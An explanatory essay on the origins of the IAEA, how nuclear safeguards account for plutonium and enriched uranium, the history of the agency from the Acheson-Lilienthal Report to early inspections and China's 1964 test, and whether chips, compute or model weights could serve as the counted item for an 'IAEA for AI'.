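# The origins of the IAEA, the counting of fissile material, and whether AI has an equivalent

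## Fissile material and what nuclear safeguards check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, promotes the civilian use of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not use that technology to make bombs. It was founded in 1957, but became best known for these checks only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under that treaty, nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA verify the promise. Safeguards are the accounts, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections that the agency uses to do so. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

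Most of this effort goes into tracking fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei. Very few substances can keep this going fast enough to explode. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

### Why the material is the hard part

A bomb needs a design, conventional explosives, electronics, people who can machine metal precisely, and fissile material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls getting the material the hardest step, and designing and assembling the bomb relatively simple. Well over half of Manhattan Project spending went to the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium, and only a few percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. The Hiroshima bomb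 worked by firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and its designers trusted the mechanism enough to use it without a full test. A plutonium bomb is harder to design because a shell of explosives must squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides, and the Los Alamos team tested that design before it was used.

The IAEA's planning figures partly support the claim that material is the hard part of making a bomb. Its 2022 safeguards glossary gives seven to ten days as the time needed to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components. But the estimate assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else, so it doesn't show that everything else is easy. In a booklet explaining safeguards to general readers, the IAEA (1983) cautioned that there is a significant technological gap between having the material and having a device that explodes,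 and that a missile warhead is a good deal further off. The claim about material is therefore much stronger for a first, crude bomb than for an arsenal.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

There are two routes to the material. One starts with natural uranium, which is more than 99% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Isotopes are forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. These two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them. An enrichment plant has to use the difference in weight, which is little more than 1%. The usual method today is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators connect hundreds or thousands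 of them and pass the gas from one to the next.

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20% upward, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those percentages make it look. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4% leaves 24 of those 140, and enriching it to 20% leaves four. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material, and as Baker notes, its operators can rearrange the same centrifuges to enrich the uranium the rest of the way.

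The other route is plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside any uranium-fueled reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, workers can separate it chemically. But spent fuel is radioactive enough to kill an unprotected person quickly, so they have to chop it up, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium by remote control, behind thick shielding. Engineers call this reprocessing. A state on this route needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, because it cannot make a bomb from plutonium that is still in the spent fuel.

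Reactors are fairly common, while enrichment and reprocessing plants are not. At the end of 1982, according to the IAEA's booklet, the agency had 143 power reactors and 177 research reactors under safeguards, but only six reprocessing plants and four enrichment plants. The world total was higher, since most of the large plants handling bomb-usable material stood in states that already had nuclear weapons, and none of those was under safeguards. Even so, the places where a new nuclear power could get its material were few and expensive, and most governments knew where they were. (Centrifuge plants have since made enrichment easier to hide than it was with the huge plants of the 1940s.)

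Fissile material is the standard example of a chokepoint, an input that every route to a dangerous technology needs and that few can make, so that controlling it controls the technology. Inspectors can also measure it, which is not true of every chokepoint. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that instruments can detect and identify. According to the IAEA's booklet, conventional explosives, poison gases and bacteria are much harder to account for. When inspections began, nuclear material was also scarce and costly, and only a few countries had any, so in most places inspectors could start counting from zero.

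### The significant quantity

To plan inspections, the IAEA has to decide how much missing material would matter. It uses a threshold called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb. The values below come from the IAEA's glossary, as do the estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

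| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

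The uranium figures refer to the weight of uranium-235 in the material, not its total weight. About 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235. In reactor fuel enriched to 4%, it takes nearly two tonnes of uranium to contain 75 kg. The threshold for low-enriched uranium is higher because the material would first need further enrichment, which leaves some of the uranium-235 behind.

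A significant quantity is larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction, because it includes the metal that a bomb-maker would lose in processing and machining. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a significant quantity of 8 kg allows for some waste. The figure does not measure political importance. According to the IAEA's booklet, one missing significant quantity could have serious repercussions in a state without nuclear weapons but would mean almost nothing in a state with thousands of warheads.

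Critics say that 8 kg of plutonium is too high a threshold, since a skilled designer needs less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA concedes in its 1983 booklet that the highly sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states can significantly reduce the amount needed, and treats those techniques as special cases. That was reasonable for a country building its first bomb alone, but it is less so for one that has obtained a tested design from someone else.

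Moore attributes the decision not to lower the number mostly to money. The agency inspects often enough that nobody should be able to remove a significant quantity between visits, so cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kg would mean inspecting about twice as often. Member governments would have to pay for that, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. This leaves a known gap, because a state able to build a bomb from 4 kg could take enough for one while staying under the amount that inspections are designed to catch. Inspectors might still notice, but they would be less likely to.

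### Preventing, detecting and finding

Safeguards can deter a government from diverting nuclear material to bombs, since it may decide that the attempt is not worth it if it expects early discovery. The glossary calls this deterrent effect essentially non-quantifiable. The IAEA cannot physically stop a state that decides to take material out of its own store. Prevention is up to governments, which post guards against thieves, prosecute smugglers and refuse to export sensitive equipment.

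Safeguards directly detect diversion, the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use. Declared material is material that the state has reported to the IAEA. Inspectors check the state's accounts, in which opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the stock on hand. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis, and seal or film whatever is not supposed to move. To cheat, a state would have to fool them, for example by replacing real assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection. It could also leave the declared stock alone and make new material in a declared plant, by putting unreported uranium into a reactor and removing it once some of it had turned into plutonium. Inspectors look for that too, and they have a fair chance of seeing it because they already visit the plant.

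Finding undeclared activity, meaning nuclear material or work that a state has not reported to the IAEA, is a different problem because inspectors have no records to compare with the stock and don't know which building to visit. In 1983 the agency said that its inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities, and that no state would allow such a search. It expected national intelligence services to notice any large secret plant. The agency still depends heavily on tips from intelligence services and on satellite images, but since 1997 it has also offered states a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

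For most states, the IAEA reports only that the declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. To find that *all* of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, the agency must also have looked for undeclared material and found no sign of any. It reached that finding for 75 states in its report on 2025, according to an EU (2026) statement to the IAEA's Board. It was still evaluating another 63 states that have the Additional Protocol in force.

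### Who runs the IAEA, and what it can do about a violation

The IAEA's member states meet once a year in a General Conference, which held its 70th session in September 2026. Between conferences, the most important body is the 35-state Board of Governors. The inspectors belong to the Secretariat, a permanent staff that works under a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi. The member governments set the budget.

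*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the agency's founding Statute deals with violations. Inspectors give their findings to the Director General, who reports any non-compliance to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all member states, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of supplied equipment, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds majority there. None of these penalties would deter a government set on having a bomb. Economic sanctions and military force are matters for the Security Council, where five states hold a veto.

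The agency can report a state to the Security Council because it cannot verify that the state is complying, as Baker explains, and inspectors do not have to prove that a bomb program exists. In practice, the agency does not report every anomaly. Iran is the current example. After Israeli and US strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped cooperating with the agency and refused inspectors access to the bombed facilities. In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*). Iran did not comply, and on September 9 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report it to the Security Council. Russia and China, which both hold vetoes there, voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore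 describes Council action as unlikely. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the permanent members allowed the Council to act, first with demands and then with several rounds of sanctions.

An "IAEA for AI" is any proposed international body that would verify limits or rules on advanced AI. It would need something to count, as the IAEA counts plutonium. The three main candidates are AI chips, training compute and model weights. AI chips are specialized processors for training and running AI models, and usually many thousands of them work together. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, which are stored in a file and make up a working model. Baker, who studied the nuclear record for its lessons on AI treaties, would build verification on the chips. They are physical objects in data centers,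 and inspectors could visit them much as they visit a fuel store. But Baker's case depends on preparations, including secure ways to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's data and software.

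## Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA, 1946–1957

### International ownership or inspection

The first detailed plan for controlling nuclear energy rejected reliance on inspection, the method the IAEA now uses. Early in 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants how an international body could keep countries from making atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and its leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The consultants concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone offered no prospect of security as long as governments could run their own enrichment plants and reactors. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the State Department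 official who oversaw the work.

Their reasons were partly technical. The work toward reactor fuel and toward a bomb is the same for most of the way, so inspectors would mostly be watching lawful activity and guessing at its purpose. The consultants cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant then in use, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. They doubted that able scientists would want a job that was mostly policing and auditing. They also thought that an agency without its own research would fall behind and end up searching for factories without knowing how they worked. But they put more weight on politics. Countries with their own nuclear industries would suspect each other of cheating, and that suspicion would give each of them a reason to start a secret program.

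The consultants proposed instead that an international authority own or operate everything dangerous, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Governments and companies could do the rest under license. The authority would still need inspectors, but their task would be easier, because if nobody else could lawfully run an enrichment plant, an inspector who found one would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert everyone else, and the consultants reckoned that it would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

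The plan relied on uranium as a chokepoint, since no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants did not expect anyone to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future. American scientists did so in a bomb in 1952, but uranium remained a chokepoint because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. The consultants had also suggested "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in an isotope that would spoil it for bombs. Less than a month later, in an April 9 press release reproduced in Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls*, the State Department conceded that a country with the right separation plant could undo the mixing.

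Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a version of the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept international ownership and added fixed penalties for states that broke the rules. No great power would be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the whole system was working. Baruch also quoted a November 1945 declaration in which the United States, Britain and Canada had said that no safeguards would by themselves "provide an effective guarantee against production of atomic weapons" by a determined aggressor.

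Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require governments to destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, with no international inspection. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet position.

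Gromyko presented the full proposal on June 11, 1947. Mines and plants would stay in national hands, and an international commission would inspect them periodically. Its staff could weigh and analyze material, check it against the operators' accounts, and open a special investigation if they suspected a violation. In *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986), Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation at the time, finds the scheme very similar to the NPT. One large difference is that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018) recounts from the archives that Western delegates rejected the proposal because such inspections would not find secret weapons programs. The objection was sound, and it applied equally to the safeguards the same governments accepted twenty years later.

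Neither side could accept the other's order of steps. As Goldschmidt explains, the United States relied on its few bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and wanted to see inside the Soviet Union before giving them up. The Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories secret to protect them from those bombs. Under the American plan, the authority would have begun with a worldwide survey of uranium, so foreign officials would have been in the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up its last bomb. The UN commission adopted the American principles in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the vote from having any effect.

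Better drafting would probably not have saved either plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists started their first reactor a few days before the December 1946 vote. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up that program, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up American weapons either.

### Eisenhower's pool of material

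With no agreement in sight, the United States tried to keep its lead. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain, and the American, British and Canadian governments together bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. Fischer (1997), who helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then worked for the agency for more than twenty years, describes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* how quickly this effort failed. Officials in Washington had thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. By then American companies were also worried about losing reactor sales to the British and the Canadians.

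In January 1953 a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer warned that the Soviet Union might before long be able to destroy the American economy in one attack. The panel could not say how many bombs that would take, and the figures Sokolski quotes from it range from 600 to 15,000. It hoped that both sides could cut their stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither had to fear a knockout blow, and it urged the president to tell the public how serious the danger was. Dwight Eisenhower, who took office that month, had a speech drafted along these lines, but the drafts were so bleak that they needed something hopeful. In August the Soviet Union tested what American officials took to be a hydrogen bomb. In September Eisenhower came up with the idea of a pool of fissile material.

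Eisenhower presented the proposal to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The nuclear powers would give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new International Atomic Energy Agency, leaving less for bombs as the deposits grew. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation, especially in countries short of power. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the pool could start "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that would come with any attempt at a worldwide inspection system (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*, 1953). The agency would only have to measure the material it received, without entering Soviet plants to check what remained.

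This was also the plan's weakness as disarmament. A government could make its deposits and produce more than it had given away, and without inspection nobody would know. In fact, by Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

The amounts offered to the agency were small and very unequal. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and promised to match what others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. The Soviet material was low-enriched, and 50 kg is less than one significant quantity, which the IAEA now sets at 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. The contribution therefore barely reduced the Soviet Union's capacity to make bombs. Most of the American pledge was probably low-enriched too, which would make it about 67 significant quantities.

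The Soviet government had little reason to give more, because its fissile material was still scarce and an equal gift would have been a much greater sacrifice for it than for the United States. It dismissed the scheme at first, and in November 1954 the United States told the General Assembly that the agency might work better as a clearinghouse, passing requests for material to suppliers without storing any itself. The pool returned to the drafts when the Soviet Union joined the negotiations in 1955, but the military case for it was already weak. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had argued before the speech that the hydrogen bomb made the size of a fissile stockpile less important.

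The civilian case for the bank also failed. Eisenhower had assumed that fissile material would stay scarce and that nuclear electricity was ready for use. By 1957 suppliers had more material than they could find customers for, and competitive nuclear power was years away. Fischer (1987), in *Looking back*, doubts that the agency would have found many customers even if it had held a store of material. The US Congress also preferred to supply countries directly so that it could choose the recipients and apply American safeguards. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. The Statute still allows the IAEA to store and guard fissile material, but the bank that Eisenhower described was never established.

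### Inspection returns at Geneva

Inspection became an issue again because the plan could help countries that received nuclear material to build weapons. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, protested to the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that Atoms for Peace would spread weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, a State Department official, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov knew more about the technology than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States proposed to stop the spread, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found."

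The American government had not worked this out before the speech. Eisenhower had discussed the proposal with only a small group of advisers, and Strauss was the only member of the Atomic Energy Commission who knew about it. State Department officials later concluded that the White House had released the proposal without considering the risks of spreading nuclear materials and technology, so they suggested that American and Soviet experts meet to discuss how to keep countries from diverting what the agency gave them.

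The meetings took place in Geneva in late August 1955, just after a large UN conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Britain, France, Canada and Czechoslovakia also took part. The physicist Isidor Rabi led the American delegation, and the Soviet side included Skobeltsyn, who had argued for inspection nine years earlier. Rabi promised at the start to treat a technical problem technically, and the delegates largely avoided disarmament and other political questions.

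They did not find a technical solution. The Americans proposed tracking nuclear fuel with instruments by adding radioactive tracers that give off high-energy gamma rays. Roehrlich calls the proposal half-baked and reports that the delegation wrote it at short notice in a Geneva hotel room. Later work showed that the method was unworkable. An American task force also estimated that even a medium-sized chemical plant, probably one for reprocessing, would need 40 full-time inspectors, so the number of inspectors required, which had worried the consultants in 1946, was still a problem.

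The talks still mattered because experts from both sides of the Cold War had discussed auditing and inspection in detail and found a way to make inspection less political. Rabi compared inspection to a contract. A country that asks the agency for a kilogram of enriched uranium agrees to supervision of that kilogram, without being accused of anything. This was easier to accept than the inspection of whole countries that the great powers had argued about in the 1940s. It also meant inspectors would have no authority to inspect anything the country had built or bought elsewhere. The item-specific safeguards of the 1960s, which covered only named facilities or shipments, grew from the same idea.

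### Twelve nations draft the Statute

The United States had already begun drafting the agency's founding document, the Statute, in early 1955. It worked with Britain, France and five countries included because they produced uranium: Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join, and an enlarged group met in Washington from February to April 1956, with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India as the other new members. The delegates met in State Department offices, with no press and no published records. At the end they followed a Soviet suggestion and voted on the draft as a whole, which let them present it as unanimous although they still disagreed about some articles.

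India was the most determined opponent of strong safeguards. Its delegation wanted to put off the subject until the agency existed and could settle terms with each country separately. It also wanted to exempt natural uranium, which India planned to use in a reactor of its own. The Soviet Union generally tried to limit the agency's powers and budget. The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of these attempts, but India did win wording in the Statute that limited the agency's safeguards rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

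Roehrlich also credits the Soviet and Indian delegations with separating membership from the acceptance of safeguards. Fischer gives a different and more specific account, in which the eight-nation draft of 1955, written before either country had joined the talks, already required safeguards only for members that received help from the agency. The two delegations seem to have preserved and narrowed a limit that the Western drafters had already set. Either way, a state could join the IAEA, sit on its Board and vote on safeguards rules while keeping its own nuclear plants closed to inspectors. India obtained a near-permanent seat on the Board under a formula its own delegation had devised for distributing seats.

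Article III of the Statute authorizes the agency to support research, supply materials and equipment, exchange information, train scientists and set safety standards. It also lets the agency apply safeguards in three situations: when the agency itself has provided help, when the parties to a deal between countries ask it to check that deal, and when a state asks for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Thailand, apparently at American prompting, added the third at the final conference in New York in the autumn of 1956. Some delegates thought this naive, since they could not imagine a government inviting inspectors in. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

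Where safeguards apply, Article XII gives the agency wide powers, and the drafters took the substance of these from agreements the United States was then signing with other countries. The IAEA can examine the design of a plant, require records and reports, and approve the method of reprocessing spent fuel. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" dealing with the safeguarded items. If they find a violation, the Board must report it to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had proposed that the agency report to the Council on questions of international security, which brought back the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

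The agency's most disputed power was in Article XII, which lets it require a state to deposit any separated plutonium beyond what its reactors need. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear program, protested that this would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries that accepted help. Several developing countries compared the safeguards to colonial rule. France and Switzerland worked out compromise wording, and the power stayed in the statute. If the agency had used it widely, it would have kept surplus bomb material out of national control, much as the 1946 planners had wanted. But the power covered only material already under safeguards.

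The drafters gave the agency no means of dealing with secret weapons programs, although Western governments had rejected the Soviet plan of 1947 because it had the same flaw. The New York conference approved the Statute on October 23, 1956, and it came into force on July 29, 1957. The agency still needed detailed rules before it could inspect anything, and its Board did not adopt the first set until 1961.

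### Promotion and inspection in one agency

Article II requires the IAEA to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that countries do not use its help for military purposes. Allan McKnight, the agency's first Inspector General, said that both Baruch's 1946 proposal and the IAEA combined control with promotion, but that the emphasis had shifted from control to promotion.

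The two halves formed a bargain in which countries that wanted reactors, training and isotopes would accept inspection in return. Several proposals for an IAEA for AI copy this exchange. In the 1950s the bargain was weak because a country could often get the benefits elsewhere. The Soviet Union required no inspections of the countries it supplied, although it made them promise peaceful use and return their used fuel. A country that returns its used fuel cannot extract plutonium from it. Inside the agency, staff who ran technical assistance tended to see safeguards as a nuisance.

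American officials knew that the program could spread the ability to make bombs. According to Roehrlich, in a State Department report completed in 1955, two years before the IAEA existed, Smith warned that Atoms for Peace would give several countries nuclear competence "at an earlier date" than otherwise. He added that the United States had not considered what should happen to the plutonium that power reactors abroad would produce. Rabi wanted controls in place before American reactors were built in other countries, and expected that even India would turn to weapons once it had plutonium. (India tested a nuclear device in 1974.) Smith's colleagues also saw that knowledge could be as dangerous as diverted material. At the UN conference in Geneva that August, France had published the chemistry of reprocessing, until then a closely guarded secret.

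The Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to abandon the policy. John Hall, who directed its international work, argued that withdrawing would embarrass the president and leave the market to suppliers who cared less about diversion. Fischer argues similarly in hindsight that nobody could have stopped the technology from spreading and that the United States at least tried to attach controls to it. This is a fair answer to critics who think secrecy would have held, but it doesn't address Smith's point about timing. If the program gave countries the skills sooner, it also shortened the time to build a working inspection system, and in 1957 the IAEA had no inspectors at work and nothing for them to inspect.

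The controls were also loose by design. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, said in March 1957 that even the best inspection might miss enough material for twenty, forty or fifty very large bombs. He did not think this would be terrible, because the other nuclear powers would still have enough weapons to deter whoever had hidden the material. Sokolski traces this attitude to the fear of a knockout blow, which would take hundreds of bombs or more. Stassen's reasoning made some sense for the Soviet Union, but none for a country that had no bombs.

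### Whether a disaster caused the founding

The IAEA's origins matter to the debate about AI partly because they bear on whether governments create such bodies only after a catastrophe. The obvious candidate is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed about 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Within three months, the American, British and Canadian leaders had called for "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards," and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan followed directly. Without the bombings, governments might have taken much longer to treat nuclear energy as something that needed international control. But the plans failed, and the American and Soviet governments spent the following years building weapons.

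The hydrogen bomb explains more about the timing. Eisenhower thought of the pool within weeks of the Soviet test of August 1953, and his speech began with the new weapons and the danger of surprise attack. Neither side had used a hydrogen bomb, so the fear was of a future disaster. The weapon gave Eisenhower a reason to propose the pool, but it also gave Strauss a reason to doubt that the pool would work.

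On March 1, 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected, and radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died. The disaster cannot have prompted Eisenhower's proposal, which he had made twelve weeks earlier. Fallout led more directly to a UN committee to study the effects of radiation. India called in 1954 for an immediate end to nuclear explosions, and the United States proposed the committee to head this off. The committee began work in March 1956, while the twelve nations were drafting the Statute. Western governments regarded fallout from weapons tests as a military matter and did not want the IAEA to handle it.

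Eighty-one governments approved the Statute, mostly because they hoped to gain something from it. The Geneva conference of 1955 had drawn some 1,500 delegates, and its president, Bhabha, had predicted that scientists would master fusion power within twenty years. Strauss had already promised electricity "too cheap to meter." Developing countries expected technical aid, which was the agency's main selling point, and uranium producers expected influence over a valuable trade. The two superpowers could use the agency to compete for friends, and it was also one of the few subjects on which they could agree after Stalin's death.

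The claim that the IAEA did not grow from a disaster is therefore true of the agency that opened in 1957 but not of the idea of nuclear safeguards, which dates from the declaration of November 1945. Hiroshima made governments want strict control, but they were unwilling to give up the sovereignty it required. They agreed on an agency eleven years later, when it offered them technology and most of them had to accept very little inspection in return.

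## The first inspections and China's 1964 nuclear test

### Reactors under 100 megawatts

When the IAEA opened, its members disagreed about whether it should start inspections. In June 1958 India asked the Board to do without a safeguards division for the time being, and the Soviet bloc, Egypt and Indonesia supported the request. The Board refused by 17 votes to 6, as Fischer records. A month later the agency appointed Roger Smith, a Canadian physicist, as the division's director and first member.

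The first case was a research reactor in Japan. Canada had in effect donated the uranium for the reactor, and both governments wanted the agency to safeguard it, mainly to get the Statute's inspection clauses into use. The Board argued for several days before it approved terms for the reactor in January 1959. Every small shipment would have needed a similar debate, so the staff began to draft general rules.

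The Board approved those rules, INFCIRC/26 (short for "information circular"), on January 31, 1961. They applied to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research and experimental reactors. Japan's first large power reactor, then under construction, would produce 585 megawatts. Even a small reactor came under the rules only if its government had agreed. A reactor fueled with natural uranium makes very roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day, so one at the 100-megawatt limit could still make more than 20 kg in a year, or over two significant quantities.

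In June 1961 the Board added rules for inspectors. A government could reject any inspector the agency proposed. It received at least a week's notice of a routine visit, the inspectors' names and a list of what they would inspect. It could also choose where they entered the country and which routes they took, and send its own officials with them. Fischer attributes these limits to the shock many governments felt at letting foreigners into what were then some of their most advanced laboratories. These governments also resented that the nuclear powers and most of industrial Europe would be exempt.

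The agency's first inspections were rehearsals. In 1962 inspectors made their first visit, to a research reactor in Norway, where they checked the design. It was a zero-power reactor, which physicists use to study chain reactions and which produces almost no heat and therefore almost no plutonium. That year the United States also invited the agency to test its procedures on four American reactors.

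### Who opposed the inspectors

India and its supporters expected to depend on nuclear power and distrusted foreign controls on programs they had just begun. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, recalls that the Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" meant to trap developing countries and stifle their science. Some of this was Cold War propaganda, but he thinks the Soviet government also had real doubts about spreading nuclear technology.

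Western European governments accepted inspection but did not want the IAEA to do it. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had formed Euratom, a regional nuclear body with its own inspectors. In November 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom with nuclear material and equipment under Euratom's safeguards instead of the IAEA's. Robert McKinney, the American member of the IAEA's Board, had warned Washington that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished." But President Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about tying West Germany to its neighbors.

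The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978, so the Soviet Union could not use the agency to monitor West Germany, the country it distrusted most. The Soviets therefore had little reason to help build a strong inspectorate, and they sided with India.

### INFCIRC/66 and what it left out

In June 1963 the Soviet representative, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled Board that his government had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. He voted to extend the 1961 rules to reactors of any size and called for a review of the whole system. India did not object either. Fischer suggests this was because Canada and the United States were selling it power reactors, which the agency could now safeguard.

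The review produced INFCIRC/66, which the Board approved unanimously in September 1965. It set out more clearly when safeguards applied and what inspectors would do. *Historical overview of international safeguards* (1983) describes a graduated system of reports and inspections based mainly on material accountancy, which means checking measured stock against the records. The Board extended the rules in 1966 to reprocessing plants and in 1968 to plants that make reactor fuel, but not to enrichment plants.

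The agency also had more to inspect, because the United States began handing over to it the inspection of reactors and fuel sold abroad, except in Euratom countries. Every customer except Japan protested at first, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. They gave in because they needed American fuel. By mid-1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 this had grown to 32 states and 78 reactors, plus two pilot reprocessing plants and two other fuel plants.

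All of these were item-specific safeguards, limited to named facilities or shipments. If a country imported one reactor under safeguards and built a second with its own parts and domestically mined uranium, inspectors could follow the first reactor's fuel, and the plutonium made in it, into other plants. They had no right to enter the second reactor or to be told that it existed. Suppliers could also leave a sale out of the system. In 1962 and 1963 South Africa and Israel notified the agency of deliveries of ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel, but Israel gave only a promise of peaceful use, and no inspector checked what became of the material.

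Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, finds that governments knew they were settling for a type of inspection that the planners of the 1940s had rejected as too weak, but thought it was better than nothing. Item-specific safeguards could cover nearly everything in a country that had to import all it used, but might cover very little in one that could build its own plants.

### The test at Lop Nur

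China exploded its first nuclear device on October 16, 1964, at Lop Nur in its far west. The People's Republic was not a member of the IAEA, and no safeguards agreement covered the plants that made the device's fissile material. Other governments could learn about the program only through intelligence.

American analysts had photographs from spy planes and satellites. They knew of a reactor at Baotou that could make plutonium, and of a building at Lanzhou that looked like an unfinished enrichment plant. Earlier nuclear powers had started with plutonium, so the analysts expected China to do the same and based their estimate of the test date on the reactor.

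The CIA's last full estimate before the test was *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated August 26. The agency's analysts judged that the Lop Nur site could be ready in about two months. But they thought the Baotou reactor had started no earlier than late 1963, and that China would need at least 18 months from then to make a bomb from its plutonium. That made mid-1965 the earliest date unless China had another source of material. The analysts admitted that it was odd to finish a test site with no bomb to test, and that they had photographed only about half the places where another reactor might be. On balance they still expected the test after the end of 1964, but it took place on October 16, 51 days after the estimate.

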